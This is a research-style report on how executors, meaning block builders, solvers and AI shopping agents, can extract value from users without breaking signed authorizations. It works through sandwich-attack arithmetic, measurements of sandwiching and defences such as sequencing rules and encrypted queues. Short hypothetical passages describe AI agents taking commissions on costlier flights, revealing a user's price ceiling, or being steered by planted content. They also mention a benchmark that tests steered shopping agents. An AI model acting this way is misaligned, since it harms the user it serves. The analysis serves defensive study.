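# What an executor can still extract when every action needs user-signed authorization

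## What a signature fixes and what it leaves open

An executor is whoever carries out an action that a user has authorized, such as a stockbroker, an AI agent that books flights, or a firm that puts together the next batch of transactions on a blockchain. In many of these arrangements, the user now signs a message with a cryptographic key, and anyone who receives the message can check what the user permitted. If the checks work, the executor can use the user's money only in ways the message covers. But most such messages cover more than one outcome, so the executor can pick one that is worse for the user and better for itself while keeping to every term the user signed.

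Blockchain traders met this problem early, on public ledgers where researchers could measure it. The same problem now arises with AI agents that shop and pay. Google's payment protocol for such agents lets a shopper sign the rules for a purchase in advance, so the agent can, for example, buy concert tickets when they go on sale with no human present (PYMNTS, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*).

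### What the check establishes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software usually condenses it into a short digest, then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the three match.

According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, verifying a signature detects unauthorized changes to the message and authenticates the signer. A valid signature also gives the recipient evidence to show a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown the message later, a property known as non-repudiation. This can also work against the user, because an executor who has made a poor trade for them can use the signature to prove that they agreed to the terms.

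A signature covers only the message, which was complete before the executor began. It therefore cannot show whether the executor chose well among the outcomes the message allows. NIST warns that conforming to the standard does not guarantee the security of the surrounding system.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, make a similar distinction for AI agents. Software can give a yes-or-no answer on whether an action would follow the rules, such as staying under budget or calling only permitted tools, and can confirm that answer afterwards. They argue that whether the action would do what the user wanted can only be estimated, because intent has no formal definition to check against. Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It cryptographically binds the amount, merchant and time window, and carries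 the user's open-ended instructions with no claim to enforce them. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but object to the name, which may lead auditors and users to think somebody has verified that an action does what the user wanted as well as that it follows the rules.

### From one transaction to a set of outcomes

On Ethereum, a public blockchain, even a precise signed message leaves much open. A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions*, it specifies a recipient, an amount, a serial number, fee ceilings, and optional data that call a function in a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain). The user's software broadcasts the transaction to the mempool, a public queue of pending transactions. The transaction takes effect once a validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, includes it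 in a block, an ordered batch of transactions. Specialized firms called block builders do most of the choosing and ordering, and they bid to have a validator adopt their block. Each transaction runs on the ledger state left by the previous one. No field in the signed message fixes the transaction's place in the block or the state in which it will run.

This hardly matters for a plain payment, since the recipient gets the same amount either way, but it matters a good deal for a token swap, the exchange of one blockchain asset for another. On an exchange such as Uniswap, the user swaps against a liquidity pool, a reserve of two tokens that other people have deposited. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, its pricing formula requires that the product x · y must not fall. Ignoring fees, someone who pays in an amount a of the first token receives y · a / (x + a) of the second,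 and each such purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

Ethereum's documentation gives the example of a swap of 1,000 USDC (a token that tracks the dollar) for at least 0.25 WETH (a token form of Ethereum's own currency). In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 USDC and 260 WETH, the amount the user receives depends on who traded first.

| What happened in the pool beforehand | WETH for 1,000 USDC | Does the swap go through? |
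|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2597 | Yes |
| Someone bought WETH with 10,000 USDC | 0.2546 | Yes |
| Someone bought WETH with 20,000 USDC | 0.2497 | No, it falls short of 0.25 |

The signature lets the trade execute at a worse rate than the quoted 0.2597, as long as the rate doesn't fall below the floor of 0.25. This gap, a little under 4%, is the user's slippage tolerance.

In *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks*, a post for the investment firm Paradigm, Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn (2023) define an intent as a signed message that allows a set of state transitions from a given starting state. A transaction is the special case that allows only one. In practice, a transaction spells out how to do something, while an intent states what the user wants and within which limits, and leaves the method to someone else. The swap above permits a single transition from each state of the pool, but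 the block builder has a say in which state that will be, so an ordinary swap already behaves like an intent when judged by its outcomes. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn write that traders are generally harmed where transactions give up a high degree of freedom to whoever executes them, as slippage limits do, and that designs that give up more freedom call for more caution.

With explicit intents, the executor is often a solver, a party that competes to fulfil intents and chooses how to do so. A user might sign that 100 X may leave the account if at least 200 Y arrives. On one such system, described in CoW Protocol's *Solvers*, a smart contract verifies the signature and enforces the limit price and quantity, but the user relies on competition among solvers for anything better than the limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with AI agents on blockchains, sets a similarly weak formal requirement.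 It counts a solver as faithful if the final state satisfies all the constraints in the intent, even if the solver delivers 200 Y when 230 Y was available.

The permitted set of a signed authorization is all the outcomes that would satisfy it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of advance commitments by block producers, describes an intent as containing a predicate, a true-or-false condition under which the user lets the funds move. In those terms, the permitted set is every outcome for which the predicate is true. Some permitted sets are tiny. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes an authorization that fixes the wallet, network, asset, recipient and exact amount, and sets a fee ceiling and an expiry time. This leaves open little more than the size of the fee and when the withdrawal happens before expiry. A shopping budget with a deadline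 has a much larger permitted set.

### Measuring what the user loses

A mandate, a signed credential for an AI agent, might allow any flight under $600 that arrives before noon. If a suitable flight costs $420 but the agent books one for $590 that lands at eleven, every check still passes, because the signature is valid and the price and arrival time are within the limits.

To say what went wrong one needs a benchmark outcome: what the user would have received had the executor used the same permission in the user's interest. Call it b, and write u for how good an outcome is from the user's point of view. The user's loss from an actual outcome x is then

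L(x) = u(b) − u(x).

If the two flights suit the traveller equally well apart from the fare, the loss is $170. The worst case is the largest loss among the permitted outcomes that the executor could bring about. Here it is just under $180, because the fare must stay below $600. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (2025), which writes such definitions in a proof-checking language, also had to handle amounts that can approach a limit without reaching it. An adversary who can take any amount below 1, but not 1 itself, has no maximum, so the careful definition uses the least upper bound.

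A limit of some kind keeps the worst case finite. In *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, Ferreira and Parkes (2022) state as a theorem that the user's price can be arbitrarily bad if trading is free, the user has set no price limit, and the block producer can insert and order transactions freely.

Most of the blockchain literature measures the executor's gain rather than the user's loss. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the most that anyone can gain by including, excluding, inserting or reordering transactions. Flashbots, a research group, defines it as the largest increase in the extractor's balance across all valid sequences of blocks. The executor's gain can differ greatly from the user's loss. If the airline pays the agent a $20 commission for the $590 booking, the agent gains $20 and the traveller loses $170. Some MEV does users no harm. A trader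 who buys a token on one exchange and sells it at a higher price on another earns MEV and, as Ethereum's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* notes, brings prices into line for everybody else. Within-bounds extraction is narrower, covering only value that an executor or its partners gain at the user's expense without violating the signed authorization.

The benchmark has to start from the state of the world before the executor interfered, because an executor that can change the benchmark can always make the user's loss appear to be zero. In the pool example, suppose the block builder itself makes the purchase with 10,000 USDC just ahead of the user's swap. The user then gets 0.2546 WETH, which is no loss compared with the pool just before the swap, but a loss of 0.0051 WETH, about 2%, compared with the pool at the start of the block. If the builder then sells at the raised price, it has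 completed a sandwich attack.

Ferreira and Parkes therefore measure from the pool's state before the block, which the block's producer cannot alter. They concede that a party producing several blocks in a row could alter it, and assume that a different party produces each one. They also note that not every shortfall is theft, because when two ordinary users buy the same token, the second pays more even without manipulation. The 0.0051 WETH is extraction only if the executor or a partner made the earlier purchase.

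Conventional finance has the same problem with benchmarks. *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020) describes a client who agreed to exchange $3.5 billion for pounds at "the fix", a reference rate still to be determined. The client alleged that the dealer, HSBC, pushed the rate by doing much of its own buying while the fix was being set. Fixing the price at the time of the agreement prevents this, but the dealer then bears the risk that the market moves and may want payment for it. That tradeoff concerns which price to write into a contract. For judging execution afterwards, an early reference point is common. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), for example, defines a US measure of execution quality against the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer when the order arrived. But fares and prices also move by themselves, so the benchmark here is an outcome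 rather than a price: what a loyal executor would have obtained from the untouched state, given the same outside events.

A harder objection concerns u. Nearly everyone agrees that more tokens are better in a swap, but the $590 plane ticket may have had more legroom that the traveller would gladly have paid for. Bhatia and Neuman hold that no later evidence can settle this, because feedback after the purchase is a noisy proxy, distorted by knowledge of the outcome. They are probably right about open-ended purchases, in which case the $170 figure depends on an assumption about what the traveller wanted. Loss figures are therefore more trustworthy for swaps than for shopping, unless an experimenter has specified in advance what the shopper wants.

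### Four freedoms and three kinds of executor

Within-bounds extraction excludes forgery and key theft, because in both cases the user never gave permission. It also excludes agents that exceed the permission they have. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures that last behaviour, and counts a breach whether or not any harm follows. Within-bounds extraction causes harm without a breach, and that harm tends to be permanent. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that traders can profit from MEV without violating protocol rules, and that nobody can reverse a finalized transaction without breaking the assumptions the ledger depends on.

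An executor that stays inside the permission still has four freedoms, and the flight mandate has room for all of them.

- Order: two travellers have signed mandates and one $420 seat is left, so whichever mandate the agent carries out first gets it.
- Information: the agent lets the airline know that this customer will go up to $600, and the quote rises.
- Timing: the agent waits until the cheap fare has gone, then books the best of what remains.
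- Selection: both flights are on the screen and the agent takes the dearer one.

With timing the choice of benchmark matters again. Measured at the moment of booking, the agent that waited did nothing wrong.

Executors also differ in why they choose badly. Some have an interest of their own. Baldauf and colleagues point to evidence that brokers sometimes send clients' orders to inferior venues to collect rebates. Others have nothing to gain, but a third party steers them. Security researchers have long called one version of this the confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an AI agent manipulated by planted content into serving an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The steering can also be ordinary commerce. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in nine simulated marketplaces designed to favour the platform's preferred products, and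 repeats each task with the steering switched off.

An executor can also be biased without being corrupt. An agent might tend to choose the first item in a list, even though nobody is paying it to or exploiting the habit. The traveller can lose the same $170, and the receipt looks the same as it would from a corrupt agent. This is a loss without extraction, unless an airline notices the habit and arranges to be listed first. The distinction matters because a fine may deter an agent's owner who takes commissions, but it will do little about a habit the owner has never noticed.

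## Ordering: how trades placed around a user's trade consume the price limit

Whoever decides the order of transactions can make a user's trade execute at almost exactly the worst price the user signed for. The usual method is the sandwich attack described above, in which the attacker buys just before the user buys and sells just after. Because the pool sets its prices by a formula, one can calculate in advance how much an attacker can gain from a given price limit.

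### The arithmetic

Suppose a pool holds 2,000,000 USDC and 1,000 ETH and charges no fee, so every trade leaves k, the product of the two reserves, unchanged. A user wants to spend 20,000 USDC. If nobody trades first, the pool ends with k / 2,020,000 = 990.099 ETH, and the user receives the remaining 9.901 ETH. With a slippage tolerance of 1%, the user signs a minimum of 9.802 ETH.

Write x for the pool's USDC reserve, v for what the user spends, s for the tolerance and a for what the attacker spends first. The pool holds k/(x + a) ETH after the attacker's purchase and k/(x + a + v) after the user's. The user receives the difference,

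k · v / ((x + a)(x + a + v)).

The attacker wants to buy as much as possible without making the user's trade fail. It therefore sets this amount equal to the signed minimum, (1 − s) · k · v / (x(x + v)), which gives

(x + a)(x + a + v) = x(x + v) / (1 − s).

For this trade, a comes to about 10,126 USDC.

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | |
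| Attacker spends 10,126 USDC | 2,010,126 | 994.963 | Attacker gets 5.037 ETH |
| User spends 20,000 USDC | 2,030,126 | 985.161 | User gets 9.802 ETH, the minimum |
| Attacker sells 5.037 ETH | 2,019,798 | 990.198 | Attacker gets 10,328 USDC, a gain of 202 |

By the end, the attacker has sold back all its ETH, so the pool's ETH is down only by what the user received. The user paid in 20,000 USDC, but the pool gained only 19,798 and the attacker kept the other 202. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives the general formula for this profit as s · v · (x + v) / (x + s · v). When the trade is small compared with the pool, the profit is close to s · v, the tolerance times the size of the trade, which is roughly everything the user was prepared to give up.

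Real pools usually charge a fee, which goes to the people who deposited the tokens. On Uniswap's standard pools, the fee is 0.3%. The attacker pays it twice, when buying and when selling.

| Pool fee | Tolerance | Attacker's first purchase | Attacker's gain | User's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,126 USDC | 202 USDC | 0.099 ETH |
| 0.3% | 1% | 10,141 USDC | 140 USDC | 0.099 ETH |
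| None | 3% | 30,845 USDC | 606 USDC | 0.297 ETH |
| 0.3% | 3% | 30,891 USDC | 420 USDC | 0.296 ETH |

The fee cuts the attacker's gain by almost a third, and the difference goes to the depositors. It does not reduce the user's shortfall, because the attacker still pushes the price to the limit. Tripling the tolerance triples both the attacker's gain and the user's shortfall.

The fee gives small trades some protection. A sandwich is profitable only if the user's own purchase moves the price by more than the two fees, which in this pool takes a trade of about 6,000 USDC, or 0.3% of the USDC reserve. In a pool a hundredth the size, 60 USDC would be enough. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) gives this as a possible reason why sandwich attacks are so common among newly created tokens, whose pools tend to be very shallow.

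The fee also caps the size of the attacker's most profitable first purchase, but a user who sets no price limit can still lose heavily. In this example, the attacker's profit would peak at a first purchase of about 4.7 million USDC. The user would then receive 0.89 ETH for 20,000 USDC, and the attacker would gain about 9,750 USDC. At any ordinary tolerance, the signed limit keeps the attacker's purchase far smaller.

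*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes three consecutive transactions in one block on 10 May 2025. An attacker bought about 319 million RATO tokens, a user spent 0.83 ETH on the same token, and the attacker then sold its whole holding. The user received 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, a loss of nearly 6%, and the attacker made about $128.

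### Why not just sign a tighter limit?

A swap needs some tolerance because other people trade between signing and execution, and without it the swap fails if the price moves even slightly against the user. A failed swap still costs a network fee, and the price may be worse by the next attempt. But an attacker can also use the tolerance to work out how far to push the price without making the swap fail.

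Heimbach and Wattenhofer work out how tight a limit has to be to make an attack pointless. They prove that the attacker's profit can't exceed the user's loss, which is at most the tolerance times the value of the trade. The attacker must also pay network fees for two transactions. If b is the fee for one, no attack pays as long as

tolerance < 2b / value of the trade.

With b assumed to be $4, a $1,000 trade is safe with a slippage tolerance below 0.8%, a $10,000 trade below 0.08% and a $100,000 trade below 0.008%. A single default, such as the 0.5% that Uniswap's website then suggested, is therefore tighter than necessary for small trades and far too loose for large ones.

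They also estimate the cost of failure, using the pool's recent price movements to predict how often a given tolerance would make the trade fail. If the user can stay below the safe threshold without failures costing more than a sandwich would, the best tolerance is just under that threshold. Otherwise, the best tolerance is where the two expected costs balance, and the user accepts that an attack may happen.

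They tested this rule by simulating trades in eight Uniswap pools at each of 120,000 blocks from January 2021. In the USDC–WETH pool, the 0.5% default left a $10,000 trade open to attack in 119,747 of those blocks, at an average cost of 0.51%. Under their rule, the trade was never open to attack. It failed at least once in 6,814 blocks, but the average cost was only 0.014%. A $100,000 trade was still open to attack in 101,371 blocks under the rule, but its average cost fell from 0.50% to 0.03% because the limit left attackers less to take.

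The simulation assumes that somebody exploits every profitable opening and gets the position in the block for free, so it probably overstates the savings. A bigger problem for using the rule today is that network fees have fallen, which makes smaller sandwiches worthwhile. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a Flashbots post on attacks in March 2026, includes one in which the attacker's two swaps together cost $1.22. At that cost, the safe tolerance for a $1,000 trade drops from 0.8% to about 0.12%, well below the old default.

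### From bidding wars to bundles

People were discussing as early as 2013 how block producers could profit from ordering transactions, according to *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The idea drew little attention until exchanges such as Uniswap gave producers trades worth reordering. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020), Philip Daian and colleagues named this profit "miner extractable value", since miners then produced Ethereum's blocks. They described bots that outbid one another in network fees to get an early place in the block. They also warned that if the extractable value in past blocks exceeded the ordinary reward for producing a new one, producers would have a reason to rewrite the ledger's recent history.

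At that time a sandwich was risky because the attacker had to guess which fees would put one transaction just ahead of the user's and another just behind, and a rival might outbid the attacker. Flashbots removed most of this risk by letting bots submit bundles. A bundle sends the attacker's two trades and the user's signed trade to the block producer in a fixed order, and the user's signature remains valid even though someone else assembled the bundle.

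Bundles also changed who keeps the money. Anyone can look for openings in the public queue, so bots bid against one another for the place in the block. ESMA reports that they often pay 90% or more of their revenue to the block's proposer, who controls the order of trades.

### How much sandwiching there is

Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues made the most thorough recent count in *No Place to Hide* (2026). They looked for addresses that bought in a pool and resold the same amount, to within 1%, with someone else's purchase in between. To exclude ordinary fast traders, they kept only bots that did this at least 100 times, profited on at least 60% of attempts, and devoted at least a quarter of their swaps to it.

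Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwiches of publicly visible trades on Ethereum between July 2023 and June 2026, or about 1,600 a day. They were carried out by 195 bots, with a median profit of around $10. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* reports more than 4,400 a day from October 2022 to September 2024, using data from the firm EigenPhi. The periods and methods differ, but Heimbach and colleagues also see the daily count fall sharply within their window, so the decline is real. One likely reason is that the publicly visible share of swaps fell from 60% to under 20% as users moved to private channels, though bots have exploited those too.

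These totals depend heavily on how a sandwich bot is defined. If a bot must devote a third of its swaps to sandwiching instead of a quarter, the Ethereum count drops from 1.79 million to 0.76 million, mainly because a single bot with 985,291 sandwiches no longer qualifies. If the threshold is a tenth, the count rises to 2.74 million. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) shows why a filter like this is necessary. It finds that on rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, most patterns that look like sandwiches are not genuine attacks, and the median return on these patterns is close to zero.

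Solana, a faster and cheaper blockchain, has far more sandwiches. Heimbach and colleagues count 28.0 million over the same three years, from 8,631 bots that took $383 million and kept $345 million after fees. ESMA cites a separate report of 1.55 million sandwiches by one program in the 30 days to 5 January 2025, or about 52,000 a day. Heimbach and colleagues find a similar rate, 46,000 a day, for the months around that period.

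Dollar figures need more caution than counts. ESMA puts average sandwich revenue on Ethereum at $16.8 million a month, using EigenPhi data from December 2022 to January 2025, but says that little is known about how EigenPhi calculates its figures. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* shows how such figures can go wrong. EigenPhi's dashboard displayed $4.75 million in sandwich profits for the 30 days before the post was published, and three attacks accounted for 99% of that total.

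In one of the three, the user swapped $1.44 for an obscure token and the dashboard showed a loss of $1.79 million. The software did not account for the 90% fee that the token's contract charged on every trade, so it credited the attacker with tens of thousands of tokens that the attacker didn't have. In another, the attacker's final trade paid half a dollar for a tiny fraction of a token, which implied a price of about $5 billion per token. The dashboard then valued the attacker's remaining 0.000473 tokens at $2.36 million, though they were worth less than a cent on Uniswap.

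Correcting these three cases lowers the average profit per attack from about $76 to less than $1, and the average harm per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22. Flashbots builds software for this market and benefits if trading on Ethereum looks safe, but the transactions are public and anyone can check the calculation. The bots paid $1.40 million in fees and tips over the month and, after the correction, made about $50,000 in profit. Users lost much more than the bots earned, and nearly all of the difference went to block producers or to fees that the network destroys.

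It's unclear how much similar errors inflate ESMA's older average. They are less likely to affect the Solana total, because Heimbach and colleagues count a sandwich only if the attacker resold at least 99% of what it had bought, which leaves few tokens to misprice. The total still depends on how a bot is defined. Requiring half of a bot's swaps to be sandwich trades would reduce the 28.0 million attacks to 18.0 million.

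### Rules that anyone can check

One way to prevent this harm is to restrict the block producer's freedom to choose the order of trades. Ferreira and Parkes study verifiable sequencing rules, which take the pool's state at the start of the block and the set of transactions in it, and return the orders in which those transactions may run. Anyone can quickly check whether a block complies, so a producer who breaks the rule leaves proof and can face a penalty.

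Before each transaction, the greedy sequencing rule compares the pool's current price with its price at the start of the block. If the current price is better for buyers, the next transaction must be a purchase, and if it is better for sellers, the next must be a sale. Once only purchases or only sales remain, the producer may run them in any order.

This defeats the sandwich in the first table. After the attacker's purchase, ETH costs more than at the start, so the next trade has to be a sale. The only sale in the block is the attacker's own, so the attacker has to sell its 5.037 ETH before the user's trade raises the price, and gains nothing. The user then receives the full 9.901 ETH. Ferreira and Parkes prove in general that every user either gets a price at least as good as if theirs were the only transaction in the block, or gets a worse one from which the producer gains nothing.

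They also prove that under every sequencing rule, some sets of transactions let the producer make a risk-free profit while obeying the rule. This is possible because the producer still decides what goes into the block and can add its own trades. *MEV Makes Everyone Happy under Greedy Sequencing Rule* (2023) makes the same point about the greedy rule.

Suppose Ann wants to sell 10 ETH and Ben wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH, in the same pool as before and without a fee. If Ann trades first, she gets 19,802 USDC, and Ben gets 10.099 ETH because her sale lowered the price. If Ben trades first, he gets 9.901 ETH, and Ann gets 20,198 USDC because his purchase raised the price. Whoever trades second gains about 396 USDC from the other's trade.

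Now suppose the producer runs Ann's sale, buys 10 ETH itself, runs Ben's purchase, and then sells its 10 ETH. Every step obeys the greedy rule. Ann gets 19,802 USDC and Ben gets 9.901 ETH, exactly what each would have received alone, and the producer keeps the 396 USDC. This outcome satisfies Ferreira and Parkes's guarantee for both users. But a producer acting in the users' interest would have left that money with one of them, so the gain is within-bounds extraction when measured against the benchmark outcome. The gain is also nearly twice what the ordinary sandwich earned at 1% tolerance.

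The guarantee also covers only pools of two tokens, and it starts afresh with every block, so an attacker can buy in one block, let the user's trade follow, and sell in the next. Ferreira and Parkes assume a new producer for every block, and they also suggest measuring from an older starting price. That would make this manipulation harder, because the attacker would have to hold the tokens for longer and risk a price change.

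How much this matters depends on the blockchain. Heimbach and colleagues find that only 0.2% of sandwiches of public trades on Ethereum cross a block boundary. On Solana, the figure has been 96% since October 2025. In the second half of 2024, most Solana sandwiches were still three consecutive transactions in a single block. Then large staking pools, which channel other people's deposits to validators, began withdrawing those deposits from validators they held responsible for sandwiching. The attackers spread their trades over several blocks and continued to make about 20,000 sandwiches a day. Attackers would probably respond the same way to a rule that applied only within blocks.

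### Fairness by time of arrival

Stock exchanges commonly process orders in the order they arrive. On a blockchain, thousands of computers receive the same transactions at slightly different times, so there is no single order of arrival. *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) proposed running one transaction before another if a large enough share of the computers received it first.

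This can be impossible to satisfy, even when every computer reports honestly. Suppose three computers receive transactions A, B and C. The first receives them in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. Two of the three received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A, so any order the ledger adopts contradicts at least one of these majorities. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the problem in elections.

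Kelkar and colleagues respond by weakening the guarantee. They put transactions in a cycle into the same block and guarantee ordering only between blocks. If the attacker's purchase (A), the user's purchase (B) and the attacker's sale (C) are in a cycle, the weakened guarantee still allows the order A, B, C, which is a sandwich.

Ordering transactions by arrival also rewards speed. ESMA warns of a race to place machines close to the computers that order transactions, as happened in conventional finance. Tron, a blockchain whose producers run transactions in the order they first see them, has evidently had such a race. Heimbach and colleagues found that twelve bots made 38,567 sandwiches there. They think the bots watch the public queue for a large trade and get their own purchase to the producer first, though their data can't show this directly.

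Tron says that its ordering rule blocks around 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues report that the bots they identified made a profit on 74% to 96% of their sandwiches. The two figures are compatible because the study's method detects a sandwich only if the attacker's first trade executed before the user's. Attempts in which the user's trade arrived first leave no such pattern, so the data can't show how many the rule prevented. The detected sandwiches do show that the rule fails often enough for sandwiching to be a viable business.

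Shuffling the transactions would remove the advantage of speed. *Equal Opportunity* (2025) evaluates an ordering protocol called Pompē-SRO on an example in which a successful sandwich earns the attacker $800. Under the protocol, the attacker's expected gain is $67, the same as if all six orders of the three trades were equally likely. In one of those orders the attacker loses $400. The trades in that example are very large for the pool. With the 20,000 USDC trade from the first table, the attacker would gain 202 USDC in one order, lose 203 in another and break even in the rest, so any fee would make the attempt lose money on average. On a blockchain with smart contracts, though, an attacker could try to write its trades so that they cancel themselves when the order is unfavourable, which would remove much of the deterrent.

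### One price for everybody

Batch auctions make the sequence of trades irrelevant by collecting all the orders from a short interval and settling them at a single price. An attacker who buys and sells in the same batch pays and receives the same price, so it earns nothing from the round trip. In the example of Ann and Ben, a single price of 2,000 USDC per ETH lets them trade directly with each other. Ann gets 20,000 USDC and Ben gets 10 ETH, and each gains half of the 396 USDC that the producer took under the greedy rule.

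Ferreira and Parkes chose sequential trading because a blockchain runs transactions one at a time. A smart contract that imitates a batch adds delay and computation. Batching also works best when the batch contains both buyers and sellers. If Ben's order is the only one, the ETH he is buying has to come from a pool, and an attacker can trade in that pool just before and just after the batch settles. Ben's only protection is then his signed limit, as it is without batching. Batching also makes users depend on whoever selects the orders and calculates the price, instead of on whoever sequences the trades.

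## Information: what a signed request reveals before it is carried out

Anyone who reads a signed limit learns the worst terms the user will accept. A sandwich attacker needs the signed minimum to work out how much to buy first. A seller can use a limit more directly by raising the price to meet it.

### A ceiling the seller can see

Suppose the traveller's agent may book any flight under $600. The airline sells a suitable seat for $420, and carrying one more passenger costs it $300. Of every 100 people who ask about the flight, 60 would pay $420, and 20 of those would pay as much as $599. The airline quotes everybody $420 because that earns it 60 × $120 = $7,200, while quoting everybody $599 would earn only 20 × $299 = $5,980.

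If the agent shows its mandate to the airline, the airline knows that this customer is one of the 20. It quotes $599, every check passes, and the traveller pays $179 more for the same seat.

The agent could instead send a zero-knowledge proof that the ceiling is at least $420. The airline can verify this but learns nothing else about the ceiling. It now knows that the customer is one of the 60, and that one in three of them would pay $599. Quoting $599 would earn it about $100 on average, while the old price would earn a certain $120, so it has no reason to change the quote. This holds for other numbers too. If $420 is the most profitable single price for everybody, it is also the most profitable price for those who would pay at least $420, because the people ruled out would not have bought at any higher price either.

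The protection fails if the airline can ask for proofs before it quotes a price. It could ask whether the ceiling is at least $500, then at least $550, and so on. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a whole-dollar ceiling from a thousand possibilities. The airline therefore has to commit to a price first, and the agent should prove only that the ceiling covers that price. Some payment mandates can hide selected fields from a seller, but that helps only if the agent doesn't reveal the same facts in conversation.

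### Who can read a request on its way to the ledger

The minimum amount a user will accept is visible in plain text in an ordinary Ethereum swap, because the exchange's contract has to check it. The usual defences therefore hide the whole transaction until it is too late to trade ahead of it.

| Defence | Who can read the request before its place in the order is final |
|---|---|
| None (public queue) | Everyone |
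| Private channel | The user's wallet or app, the channel's operator and the block builders |
| Order-flow auction | The same parties, plus bidding bots, which see some or all of it |
| Encrypted queue | The wallet or app, and the key holders if enough of them collude |
| Commit-and-reveal | The wallet or app |
| Trusted hardware | The wallet or app, the program inside the chip, and anyone who defeats the chip's isolation |

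With a private channel, the wallet sends the signed transaction to a server, which passes it to block builders without announcing it publicly. The builders read it in full, so the user has to trust them not to exploit it. An order-flow auction also shows details of the transaction to trading bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The user gets part of the winning bid, and the auction rejects bids that would place a trade ahead of the user's.

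An encrypted queue removes the need to trust the builder. The wallet encrypts the transaction with a public key, and a committee holds the matching private key in pieces, so that decryption requires, for example, any seven of ten members. The builder orders the encrypted transactions without being able to read them. The members release their pieces only after the order is set, and the transactions then run in that order. However, seven dishonest members could decrypt transactions early, possibly without leaving a trace.

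Commit-and-reveal needs no committee. The wallet first posts only a digest of the trade combined with a random number. The random number prevents an attacker from identifying the trade by computing digests for likely trades and looking for a match. Once the ledger has recorded the order of the digests, the wallet posts the trade and the random number, and a contract checks that they match the digest. The contract must also run the trades in the order of the digests. If it runs each trade when the reveal arrives, attackers can sandwich the reveal like any public swap.

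This method takes two steps, so users can watch the market in between and decline to reveal a trade that has turned against them. Designers can discourage this by requiring a deposit that users forfeit if they don't reveal the trade.

Trusted hardware is a processor with a protected area of memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it runs, and the wallet checks this statement before sending an encrypted request. The program reads the request in plain text. The user therefore relies on the program's code, on the chip's manufacturer, and on nobody finding a way to infer the request's contents from outside, for instance from patterns of memory use.

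These methods can hide a trade from whoever orders transactions, but a solver needs to know what the user wants to find the best way to fill an intent. Outside observers may still see which account sent a message, when, and what fee it offered.

### How well private channels have worked

In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) searched for sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions in November and December 2024. They treated a transaction as private if an archive of the public queue had no record of it before it appeared in a block. Using labels from a service that classifies MEV, they confirmed 2,932 attacks on 3,126 private transactions. The victims lost $409,237 in total, with a median loss of about $27, and the attackers made $293,786.

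Private routing can fail, but it still appears to have helped a great deal. The same data contain about 8.8 million private swaps and 3.7 million public ones, with about one victim per 2,800 private swaps and one per 30 public swaps. Before Mancino and Rezzoli applied their checks, the labelling service had marked 19,813 private transactions as victims. Even if all of those were genuine, the private rate would be only about one in 440. Part of the difference may come from who uses private channels, because professional traders send many of their own swaps that way.

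Mancino and Rezzoli call their figures lower bounds, but their count could also be too high, because they count any public transaction missing from the archive as private. One bot made 1,901 of the attacks, about 65%, which they read as a possible sign of compromise or collusion inside private channels. But that bot is not among the seven that Heimbach and colleagues identify as specialists in private trades, so some of the transactions it attacked may have been public.

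Those seven bots carried out 30,607 private sandwiches on Ethereum in three years, and similarities in their code and deployment suggest that they belong to one operator. Heimbach and colleagues first suspected the block builders, but no builder's blocks contained a clear excess of attacks. They had more reason to suspect order-flow auctions, since 63% of the victims' transactions appeared in the records of at least one.

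A bot can uncover details of a transaction by reading two auctions that each conceal part of it. MEVBlocker removes the slippage tolerance and mixes real transactions with decoys. MEV-Share publishes details that the user has agreed to disclose and identifies the transaction by a hash of its usual hash. A bot can hash the transaction hashes it receives from MEVBlocker in the same way and look for matches in MEV-Share's feed. A match shows that the transaction is real and may add details that MEVBlocker withheld.

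A third service, Blink, shows full transactions to bots it has approved. It appears in the records for 62% of the victims linked to any auction. This doesn't prove that the attacker got the trades from Blink, because many transactions passed through several services.

Private transactions can also become public by accident when a producer broadcasts a block that doesn't become part of the ledger. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 private transactions that attackers sandwiched after such an exposure. Among the attacks they could price, the median profit was $37 when the failed block was the only leak. When the transaction had also reappeared in the public queue, competition among bots reduced the median to one cent.

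On Solana, the victims since early 2025 have clustered among users of a few trading applications. Users of one, Axiom, made up 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025. Axiom had set an anti-front-running flag on 98.5% of its affected users' transactions since the flag became available, but the flag restricts only one of the routes trades take to reach a block. The data can't show whether the applications leak trades or whether their users favour tokens with shallow pools.

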